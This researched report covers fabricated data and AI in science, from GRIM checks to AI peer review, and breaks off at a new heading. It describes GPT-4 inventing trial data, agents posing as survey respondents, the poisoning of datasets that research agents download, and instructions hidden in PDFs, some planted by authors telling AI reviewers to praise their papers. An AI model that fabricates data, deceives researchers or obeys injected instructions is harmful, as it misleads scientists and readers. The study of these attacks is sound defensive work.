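In *The GRIM test* (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means"), Brown and Heathers (2016) checked 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals for impossible averages. Of the 71 articles with suitable numbers, 36 contained at least one. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error. An impossible average proves that something is wrong, but a typing mistake can produce one as easily as fraud.

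The test also weakens quickly as studies get larger. With 20 people, an average can have only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit endings, so an invented average has about a one in five chance of passing. With 100 people, every ending is possible, so 3.47 passes automatically. Critics can also misuse the test. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on smell, in which a critic assumed that each participant had given one rating. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the "impossible" averages possible.

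Related tests include GRIMMER, which checks standard deviations, and the Carlisle method, which checks whether the groups in a trial differ at the start by about as much as random assignment would produce. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* that several of these tests, including GRIM, find nothing if a forger invents plausible patients and then calculates the statistics correctly. An average that a program computes from 20 invented answers, for example, always passes GRIM.

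### A clinical trial without patients

Language models that can run code make the second approach easy. In November 2023, Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare published a letter in *JAMA Ophthalmology* about a false dataset that GPT-4 had produced when they asked for results favouring one type of corneal transplant over another. Awesome Capital's *ChatGPT Created a Fake Dataset With Skewed Results* (2023) reports that the invented patients had significantly better vision after deep anterior lamellar keratoplasty, which replaces only the front layers of the cornea, than after penetrating keratoplasty, which replaces its full thickness. The p-value was below 0.001, so chance would rarely produce such a gap if the operations worked equally well. The journalist Isaac Hanson wrote that GPT-4 could produce such datasets in minutes.

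Matthias Wjst obtained the dataset from the Italian team and listed seven flaws in a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* No values were missing, which is rare in a real trial. Some patients' names did not fit their recorded sex, a suspicious number of patients were exactly 17, and surgeons had apparently done planned operations at weekends. The later digits of some measurements were also unevenly distributed. However, Wjst found no major flaw in the correlations, and the complications matched the operations. He concluded that inventing a credible dataset was much harder than news coverage had suggested.

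That conclusion held for about a year. Wjst then worked with the original team on a follow-up, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025). In November 2024 they had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies and ran 304 forensic checks, 103 of which (33.9%) found signs of fabrication. They then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding such signs and had it make 12 more datasets. Only 14 of the 304 checks on these (4.6%) found signs of fabrication, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic.

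A statistical test with the usual 5% threshold flags about one genuine dataset in 20 by chance, so real data might produce a figure close to 4.6% if all the checks worked that way. But eight of the improved datasets still had suspicious features, and the researchers knew exactly which checks they would run. A forger who doesn't know the checks would presumably do worse, but most of the checks are public, and a forger who fails one in private can try again.

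Inventing realistic data has legitimate uses, such as testing software without exposing patients' records. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* compared GPT-4o's output with a collection of real surgical records. The model produced realistic data from a description alone, and its output closely matched the real records when the researchers supplied summary statistics of the kind medical papers routinely publish.

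### Fabricated tables

Most readers see a paper's tables but never its dataset. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) built a detector for fabricated tables, using computer science papers on language processing. They collected 1,012 recent papers written by people and had GPT-4o write 976 on similar topics with invented results.

A model can easily imitate a table's headings and row labels, but real results are untidy and harder to imitate. A new method may do better on one test and worse on another, and the gains vary in size. Compared with real tables, the invented ones had more repeated values and more columns that rose or fell steadily. TAB-AUDIT combines such features with a small language model's comparison of how predictable a table's words and digits are. In the fabricated papers, tables with conventional wording more often had unusual digits.

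The detector gave a randomly chosen fabricated paper a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one 98.7% of the time. Three doctoral students who judged 50 separate tables by eye scored the equivalent of 66%, where guessing would give 50%. At a setting meant to flag 5% of genuine papers, the detector caught 93.3% of papers fabricated with GPT-4o but only 21.8% of those fabricated with GPT-5.2, a newer model.

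Suppose 20 of 1,000 submissions are fabricated. At the rates for GPT-5.2, the detector would flag about four of them along with 53 genuine papers. Huang and colleagues so recommend using it to decide which papers people should examine first, and say that a flag is not evidence of misconduct. Their benchmark has no papers in which a model wrote up real experiments, so it can't show how much the detector responds to invented numbers rather than to the way models lay out tables.

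### Survey answers from AI agents

Researchers can also publish false data without knowing it. Many studies in psychology and political science pay strangers a dollar or two to answer questions online, and an AI agent can now fill in the answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini. It took on an age, income, education and political party for each survey and kept its answers consistent with them. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which researchers include to catch careless respondents. When a question required knowledge few people have, such as how to write code in an old programming language, it usually claimed not to know. A completed survey cost about five cents to produce and might pay $1.50.

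Careless respondents mostly add noise, which makes real effects harder to find. Westwood's agent caused a worse problem because its answers fitted the hypothesis. He tested it on an experiment about whether people are more willing to support a military strike on a country that isn't a democracy. In an earlier replication with human participants, 50% supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% a strike on a democracy, a gap of nine points. The gap in the agent's answers was 34 points, and when asked, it correctly guessed the purpose of the study in more than 84% of trials. If agents like this had made up a tenth of the sample, the measured gap would have risen from 9 to 11.5 points, and the researcher would have had little reason to question a result that supported the hypothesis.

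Westwood showed what an agent could do, but not how common agents are in online surveys. The best measurement so far is by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that people rarely failed and agents often did. These included typing rhythm and hidden instructions that only software would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. Across seven survey platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

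The tests caught every agent that ran without human help on an extended version of Westwood's instructions. They never caught an agent that an expert had built with full knowledge of the tests, but running it cost $6.23 on a survey that paid $1. The commentary *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) argues that this cost is not a reassuring safeguard because agents keep getting cheaper to run. It adds that operators can learn what to avoid from every published set of tests, and that stricter identity checks would drive away people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

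Other estimates are lower. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a Prolific-funded study that found likely machine-written text in under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of 400 from MTurk. The flagged answers were so poor that the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders test its detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger, although one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support both sides, since Prolific had the lowest failure rate of the seven platforms.

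These findings don't show how often real participants ask a chatbot for help with individual answers, and Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss such help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove AI use, but the result suggests that 6% may be too low for open-ended questions.

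### One false dataset, many honest papers

Unlike a survey contaminated by AI agents, which misleads the team that ran it, a false public dataset can mislead everyone who downloads it. AI agents increasingly choose which datasets to download. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested what happens when somebody alters a copy of a public dataset to support a false claim and posts it on a data-sharing site. They call this indirect data poisoning and know of no case outside their experiment.

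The researchers gave ordinary research questions to three agents, one each from Anthropic (Claude Code, running Opus 4.7), OpenAI (Codex, running GPT-5.5) and Google (Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3.1 Pro). The five topics were discrimination in hiring, immigration and birth rates in Europe, police traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of AI tools on people's motivation. For each topic they made two false datasets, one contradicting what the original data showed and one exaggerating it, and made only one available at a time. They also worded each topic's question in three ways, none of which mentioned a particular dataset. They ran each combination of agent, dataset and wording five times, for a total of 450 runs. The false data looked public to the agents but stayed in private storage, so nobody else could download it.

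The agents retrieved the false dataset in 84.22% of runs. The final report presented the false findings with caveats or doubts in 9.78% of all runs and without warning in 49.56%. Gemini presented them without warning in 62% of its runs, Claude in 55.3% and Codex in 31.3%. This rate also varied by topic, from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for AI and motivation. The direction of the false claim made no measurable difference, so the method could support either side of an argument.

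The agents noticed a problem in only 27 of the 450 runs (6%), and in 23 of those they attributed it to honest error. More critical wording in the question reduced the number of false conclusions, largely because the agents downloaded the false data less often, but it didn't reliably help them recognise the data as false. One agent described the false dataset as pre-registered, which it wasn't, and others accepted it while questioning the methods behind the genuine data.

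Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two defences in another 450 runs. In the first, they instructed the agent to behave like a rigorous and sceptical scientist. In the second, they added a provenance audit, which required the agent to look for credible publications that used the dataset, consider its downloads and citations, look for statistical oddities, compare it with related datasets, and ask whether somebody might have manipulated it.

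| | No defence | Sceptical instruction | Instruction and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the false data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False findings in the report, with or without caveats | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged the data | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

With the sceptical instruction alone, 16.67% of reports still gave false findings without a warning. The audit cut this to zero, but it wrongly advised against genuine data in 2% of runs. Disagreement with related datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating. That check works only while most of the related datasets are genuine, and the forger in this experiment posted one dataset at a time and didn't adapt to the audit. Experts also disagree on the topics tested, and agents might be harder to fool about something better established. Even so, the audit is an easy precaution to adopt, because it is a set of written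 instructions that anyone can add to an agent.

The experiment matters most for what readers infer when papers agree. In the earlier example, a genuine paper supported a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.3, so ten independent supporting papers had a combined likelihood ratio of about 18,000. Suppose ten honest teams analyse the same dataset and all find that it supports the claim. If the dataset is genuine, their combined ratio is only 2.67, the same as for one paper. A 10% chance that somebody rigged the dataset to support the claim lowers the ratio to 0.82 / 0.37, or about 2.2, and an eleventh team would not change it. The same limit applies to genuine data that many papers share, such as the NHANES health survey.

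Checks on the authors wouldn't help, because all ten teams exist, their code runs and they report what they found. Gyevnár and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, citing the line "doubt is our product" from a 1969 company memo. Companies that wanted favourable papers had to pay ghostwriters and recruit academics to sign the work. With a false dataset, honest scientists would do the work unpaid and sincerely describe their findings as independent.

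### What records can prove

Raw data let other people run the checks that Wjst ran. Mo and colleagues cite an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patients' data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020 and found false data in 44%. That figure applies to the trials whose data the editors had, not to medicine in general. But a model can now invent the individual readings as well, so a dataset that passes such checks is weaker evidence than it was then.

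Instrument records add detail that is tedious to fake by hand. A blood-pressure monitor, for example, can store each reading with the time and the device's serial number. But if the only copy of the file is on the authors' computer, a generative model could have written it. A digital signature made by the monitor would show that nobody had changed the file since it was signed, but not that the cuff was on a patient's arm. The evidence is much stronger when other people hold matching records for their own reasons. The hospital keeps a list of appointments and the pharmacy records how much of the drug it handed out, so a forger would have to alter both.

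Pre-registration means posting a study's plan in a public, dated registry before collecting data. The entry shows that the plan existed by that date, and readers can compare the plan with the published paper. Mo and colleagues cite a project that made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found an average of 5.4 undisclosed added outcomes per paper. A registration doesn't show that anyone treated a patient. A forger can register an imaginary trial and have a model write the plan, but can't backdate the entry and has to name a place where the trial is supposed to happen.

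Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties could certify that a dataset is real, especially in fields where data are easy to invent and hard to collect. For the blood-pressure trial, a third party would check the hospital's records.

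## Peer reviews written by machines

Most readers of a drug trial rely on the label "peer reviewed", and few will ever ask the hospital for its appointment list. But language models can now write reviewers' reports as well as papers.

### What a review certifies

Peer reviewers assess a paper's reasoning but don't verify that its patients exist, yet the label "peer reviewed" still matters a great deal. Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) note in *The AI Review Lottery* that the IPCC gives priority to peer-reviewed research, that courts give it special status, and that academic careers often depend on it. Software can use the label too. A search tool or language model choosing among thousands of documents can't quickly judge the research in them, but it can easily check whether a journal published it.

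The label "peer-reviewed" means that a paper went through a procedure, whoever or whatever wrote the reports. If a journal keeps its reports private, readers see the same label whether the reviewers spent a day on the paper or pasted it into a chatbot. Editors do see the reports, and a long, specific one used to reassure them because writing it took hours of reading. Such a report is now much weaker evidence of careful review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote detailed reviews of 22,977 conference papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each.

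Giovanni Tripepi and Maria Fusaro, of Italy's National Research Council, recently sent a paper to an international journal and got back two identical reviews. According to TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale*, Tripepi complained that both reviewers had evidently used the same AI, and the editor agreed to disregard the reviews and find new reviewers. If the wording had differed a little, the journal would probably have counted the reviews as two independent opinions.

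A second reviewer is useful largely because they work independently of the first. Suppose a reviewer misses a serious flaw half the time. Two reviewers working separately will both miss it a quarter of the time. If both copy the same model's answer, they will both miss it half the time, and the second report adds nothing.

### How many reviews AI writes

ICLR publishes its reviews, even those of rejected papers, so outsiders can study them. Latona and colleagues ran the GPTZero detector on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. After subtracting the rate at which it flagged reviews written before ChatGPT's release, they estimated that reviewers used AI assistance to write at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews.

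Pangram, another company that sells detection software, ran its classifier on the ICLR 2026 reviews in November 2025. The classifier sorts reviews into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that it labeled 15,899 reviews fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews.

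To estimate the error rate, Pangram ran the same classifier on reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It classed about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully generated. Pangram was testing its own product, but NeurIPS also cites internal and external audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, false positives would account for fewer than 80 of the 15,899 reviews. There is more uncertainty about what the reviewers did. A reviewer who read a paper closely, made notes in Portuguese and had a chatbot turn them into an English report might be placed in the same category as one who never read the paper.

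The conference organisers were cautious for a similar reason. According to ICLR's retrospective on the 2026 process, they ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs, the senior researchers who recommend decisions, which ones both detectors had classed as entirely machine-written. Area chairs were to treat this as one aspect of a review's quality, because the organisers did not want to penalise reviewers who had made sound judgements but used a model to write them up. Reviewers repeatedly flagged for poor reviews will lose their place in the pool.

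In surveys, many reviewers say they use AI. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025, and *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. According to TecnoAndroid, 59% of those users had AI write the report, which would be about 31% of all reviewers. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* found that 32% of its respondents, mostly physical scientists, had used generative AI in reviewing. Only 348 of the 30,570 people contacted replied, and they may not be typical. At *Organization Science*, a management journal, nearly 40% of reviews now contain some AI-generated text, according to the newsletter Scalene.

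### Higher scores for borderline papers

Latona and colleagues also tested whether AI-assisted reviews affect decisions. They first compared reviews of the same paper, so that differences in quality between papers could not distort the result. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. When an AI-assisted review and a human one had different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

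That difference is small, but it can matter near the acceptance cutoff. The team matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar topic that had only human reviews. The other reviewers' scores were identical within each pair. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points, on top of an acceptance rate of 73.6%. Because conference places are limited, some other papers were presumably rejected as a result.

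The matching controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Models may score papers too highly, or generous and hurried reviewers may be more likely to use them. Emi found the same pattern at ICLR 2026, where scores rose with the amount of AI in a review. Emi concluded that reviewers were using AI to judge papers, not just to write the reviews, though the scores alone can't establish this. Either way, a borderline paper's chances depended partly on which reviewers it got.

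### What conferences did about rule-breakers

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set a trap for reviewers who broke its rules on language models. Its organisers describe the rules in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Each reviewer worked under one of two policies. The first banned language models entirely, and the second allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred the second policy had to work under the first.

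The organisers then added a hidden instruction to every PDF that told language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. They also checked every match by hand, and estimated a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review across the whole conference.

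ICML's organisers caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model but used one anyway, in a total of 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. They deleted those reviews and expelled 51 people who had used a model for more than half of theirs. Many ICML authors must review other papers in order to submit their own, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing under this requirement. The conference rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions.

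The 1% figure excludes all reviewers who had permission to use a model, so it can't be compared with Pangram's 21%. The hidden instruction also mainly caught reviewers who uploaded the PDF to a model and copied out the answer. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer who knew about it could remove it.

NeurIPS used the same method later in the year, and it misled at least one reviewer. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. His suspicion was reasonable, since some authors have hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to praise them. Auer objected that such traps treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said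 researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of pasted-in AI reviews.

argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post, argues that ICML was policing a process that had already lost its meaning, with over 33,000 submissions and rules that keep adding to reviewers' work. Enforcement does have a limited reach. Deleting 795 reviews doesn't show how carefully anyone wrote the rest. Nor is it clear that the penalties will change behaviour. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and found much less direct evidence on how people adapt to such rules than on the use of AI itself.

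### AI reviewers and invented experiments

A model that writes peer reviews may have to judge a paper that another model made up. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with invented results and no experiments. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, and the team averaged the reviewers' scores.

The researchers first had the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to decide which scores counted as acceptance. They set two cutoffs. At the stricter one, the models would accept real papers at roughly the conference's own rate of 32%. Above the looser one, a real paper had at least a 50% chance of acceptance by people. They then tried five ways of making the fabricated papers persuasive, separately and together.

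| What the fabricated papers relied on | Accepted at the stricter cutoff | Accepted at the looser cutoff | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Comparisons chosen to flatter | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
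| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The AI reviewers often gave acceptance-level scores to papers they had flagged for integrity concerns. The model o3 flagged such concerns by far the most, yet it gave acceptance-level scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged, depending on the method. For o4-mini the share was at least 50% and sometimes 100%, although it flagged few papers.

At the stricter cutoff, these reviewers accepted papers with extraordinary invented results at about twice the rate of real ones. If such papers made up 2% of submissions, they would make up about 4% of acceptances. Reviewing like this makes the literature worse than no reviewing would, because an accepted paper is more likely to be fake than a submitted one.

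Telling the models to look for fabrication did not solve the problem. Among 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share flagged with an integrity concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the share accepted at the stricter cutoff also rose, from 28% to 44%. When the researchers asked only whether a paper was fabricated, without requesting a review, o3 correctly identified 98% of the fabricated papers but wrongly labeled 84% of the real ones as fabricated.

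Jiang and colleagues did not give the fabricated papers to human reviewers, so the experiment can't show that people would have done better. People also judge a paper by reading it, and expert reviewers at NeurIPS 2025 missed invented references. The human reviewers who passed one of The AI Scientist's workshop papers were at least reading about real experiments. The models in the test are now old and had no tools for running code or searching the literature. Better models would catch more inconsistencies, but a forger can use better models too, and an invented result may not contain any inconsistencies.

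### Junk submissions and a fixed acceptance rate

Fabricated papers can distort peer review even if reviewers reject every one of them. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, point out that leading AI conferences accept a fairly constant share of submissions. Submissions to NeurIPS grew from about 6,700 in 2019 to over 30,000 in 2025, but its acceptance rate stayed close to 25.5% between 2021 and 2025, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

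Suppose a conference accepts a fixed share α of everything it receives. People submit H genuine papers, and somebody adds A worthless ones, all of which the reviewers reject. The genuine papers then fill every place, and their acceptance rate is

α × (1 + A/H).

With 10,000 genuine papers and an acceptance rate of 25%, the conference accepts 2,500. If somebody adds 2,000 junk papers and the overall rate stays the same, it accepts 3,000. If it rejects all the junk, the rate for genuine papers rises to 30%. An author could therefore improve the odds for their own work by submitting papers they expect to fail.

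Shan and colleagues cite a cost of $2.33 to generate a paper and estimate that submitting it automatically would cost less than a dollar, so 2,000 junk papers would cost at most about $6,700. If each paper received four reviews, volunteers would have to write 8,000 extra reviews. The researchers tested the whole process with only one paper, which they promptly withdrew.

The scheme looks less attractive because the attacker shares the benefit with every other author. An attacker with five genuine papers would expect 1.5 acceptances instead of 1.25, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra acceptance. With 50 papers, that cost falls to about $2,700, so the scheme would suit a paper mill better than an individual, although borderline papers would gain more than the average paper. Organisers also don't always hold the acceptance rate steady. ICLR accepted 27.4% of submissions in 2026, down from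 31.7% the year before.

Shan and colleagues describe a possible attack that they did not observe. But if thousands of careless authors submit weak AI-written papers in the hope of getting in, and the conference keeps its acceptance rate, the standard for everyone else falls just as it would in a deliberate attack.

### What AI reviewers do well

The best evidence in favour of AI in peer review comes from a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025, in which people wrote the reviews and a system built from several language models suggested improvements. Zou and Thakkar report in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* that the organisers assigned 22,467 reviews to the feedback group and 22,364 to a control group. The system withheld suggestions that failed automatic checks and posted feedback on 18,946 reviews. Reviewers could ignore the advice, but 26.6% of those who received it revised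 their reviews, adopting 12,222 suggestions.

Machine-learning researchers compared reviews from before and after the feedback, without knowing which was which, and judged the later version better in 89% of cases. Authors whose reviewers were in the feedback group wrote replies 48 words longer on average, which may mean the reviews gave them more to respond to. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the two groups, so AI assistance need not raise acceptance rates when the reviewer has already formed an opinion. The experiment measured clarity and engagement but did not test whether reviewers caught more errors.

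The AAAI conference, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, went further in 2026 by having AI write reviews. Submissions had roughly doubled in a year, to nearly 29,000 (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). Every paper that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review without a score, alongside at least two human ones. Biswas and colleagues' system examined each paper in five stages, ran code to test the mathematics, searched for related work and then criticised its own draft review.

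In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was in identifying technical errors. The AI reviews also contained more technical errors and overemphasized minor issues. Among the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have noticed. These results are opinions rather than a count of errors found, and they come from respondents who knew which reviews were AI-written and chose whether to answer.

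Newer models do better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with well-paid experts who had reviewed 124 draft papers for a Harvard service. The AI reviews were judged better on every criterion, contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. GPT-5.5 did most of the judging. Because it might favour AI writing, the researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, checked claims against the manuscripts and asked former journal editors to judge a sample. The editors also preferred the AI reviews. The paper mentions two other comparisons, with conflicting results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 *BMJ Open* articles, while editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

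AI scores also predict human decisions fairly well. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested a commercial reviewing tool, AIPR, on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them rejected. AIPR scored a randomly chosen accepted paper higher than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time, and the conference had rejected 90% of the papers in the fifth that AIPR scored lowest. The study comes from the tool's maker. Agreement with reviewers is also a modest standard, since Georgantas cites experiments at NeurIPS in which a second review would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

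These results suggest that a machine-written review can be useful. A good AI review may well be more useful than a tired volunteer's when an honest paper has a mistake in its statistics. But King and Worthington used drafts from university staff, and the AAAI survey asked about ordinary submissions, so neither tested whether an AI reviewer could recognise a study that never took place.

### What a review record now shows

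Peer review at ICLR still usually involves people. If the fully AI-generated reviews were spread randomly across papers, a paper with four reviews would have a 61% chance of receiving at least one, but only about a 0.2% chance of receiving four. At a journal that uses two reviewers per paper, the same rate would leave about 4% of papers with only machine-written reviews, though nobody has measured the rate across journals.

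A detailed review now shows only that a person or a program processed the paper's text. To learn more, an editor has to know who made the judgement and what they checked. The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi quotes, points out that checking whether an AI review is any good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the ICML case, argues that peer review fails once nobody can trace a judgement to someone accountable for it.

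A labelled AI review that lists the calculations it repeated can be better evidence than an unlabelled report of unknown origin, because readers can repeat those calculations themselves. In a 2026 experiment, NeurIPS is randomly assigning consenting reviewers to work alone or with one of two versions of a built-in AI assistant. It logs every exchange with the assistant, so organisers will be able to see which judgements in those exchanges came from the reviewer and which came from the model.

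## How language models infer what experts agree on

Someone who wants to know whether a blood-pressure drug works may ask a chatbot, which answers in seconds, and never read a paper about it. The answer often includes a phrase such as "most cardiologists agree". The model infers this agreement from text, without polling any cardiologists. It can do so in several ways, and fabricated papers affect some of them much more than others.

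### What the training text supplies

A language model can most easily state a consensus by repeating one already stated in its training text. Thousands of web pages report that climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, so a model trained on those pages can write the same thing without counting climate studies. If nobody has written such a sentence, the model's answer depends on how often the claim appears and what text surrounds it. The model will make a claim sound established if it usually appears near "a randomised trial found", but not if it usually appears near "debunked".

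The amount of text matters most when models learn from training data. Fabricated papers can get through developers' quality filters because they look like good pages, and reworded copies can remain because developers remove only exact duplicates. Smith and colleagues found that models give better references on topics with more scholarly works, which also shows how much the amount of text matters.

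In principle, later text can correct earlier text. When a journal retracts a famous paper, the notice and the news stories about it enter the training data too. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether models connect a paper with its retraction. The test used 161 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and that journals had retracted before October 2023. Thelwall gave three downloadable models, running without web access, each paper's title and abstract and asked whether it had been retracted. The models' training data ran to at least nine months after the last retraction.

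GPT OSS 120B described 82% of the retracted papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 88%. Even when a model correctly reported a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong if it included any detail. The models had learned something about which papers were retracted, because they wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of their usable answers on some 34,000 other articles. But a user can learn very little from a "no", since the models gave that answer for most of the retracted papers and nearly all of the others. Many of the "no" answers explained that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, but an abstract written before the retraction couldn't mention it.

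A chatbot with web search can look up a paper's retraction notice, but only if it searches for it. Otherwise, it gives the retracted paper's claim almost as much weight as it would have before the retraction.

### What developers train a model to defer to

After the initial training, developers train a model further on examples and ratings of good answers. If they reward answers that match clinical guidelines or IPCC reports, the model learns to give such answers, possibly even where most text on the web disagrees. These answers depend on which sources the developer considers reliable, so forgers could post a thousand papers against a vaccine without changing an answer based on the guidelines.

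They could still change it by changing the guidelines, some of which already cite papers connected to a suspected paper mill. Trained deference also mainly covers subjects that developers thought about. A company will check its model's answers on vaccines and climate change, but probably not on rare eyelid disorders. A model can also stop deferring during a conversation, as Grok 3 did when it revised its climate assessment after its human co-authors supplied more papers supporting their side.

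### Documents fetched at the time of the question

Many chatbots now use retrieval, fetching documents when somebody asks a question and basing the answer on them. A search engine picks perhaps five or ten documents out of millions for the model to read. If a paper mill has sold 200 variants of one paper, several of them may take places that other studies would have filled.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how language models choose between documents that disagree. They tested 13 open-weight models (which anybody can download) from four families. Each question came with two tables about a fictional person, building or event, identical except for one detail, such as a person's nationality. The model had to choose which detail was right. Because the subjects were invented, the models couldn't have learned the answer from their training text.

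The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, first with no sources and then with a different kind of source named above each table. If naming the sources raises the probability of one answer from 50% to 60%, the model's preference for that answer's source is 10 percentage points. The researchers used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, since models also tend to favour an answer because of its position.

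All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Collectively, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users and gave the users' claim extra support in three ways.

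| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it, in percentage points | Source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| In two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 | Social media |
| In one table that named both users | 6.2 | Government |
| In two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |

Naming a second user had little effect unless the table appeared twice. Repeating one user's table had almost the full effect, even though nobody new had supported the claim. The models responded far more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it, although independent support is usually better evidence than repetition.

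An instruction to assess the sources and disregard mere repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as it had given before the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest cut came in tests that set a government agency against a claim with no source, where the shift fell from 45.9 points to 9.6 and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. When the agency was set against a social media user, the cut was 78.3%.

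So developers can reduce repetition bias, at least in one small model on one kind of question. The setting was very artificial. The models picked from fixed answers without step-by-step reasoning, and the repeated tables were identical, whereas a paper mill's variants differ in wording. Software could simply delete identical tables. Deleting duplicates is much harder when 200 papers report the same invented patients in different words, and it would be wrong if 200 teams had really obtained the same result.

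Asking a model which sources it trusts is not a reliable check, either. Schuster and colleagues asked this question, without any tables, for 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 38 of them, the stated preference was the reverse of the one shown in the model's earlier answers.

### Tools that report a share

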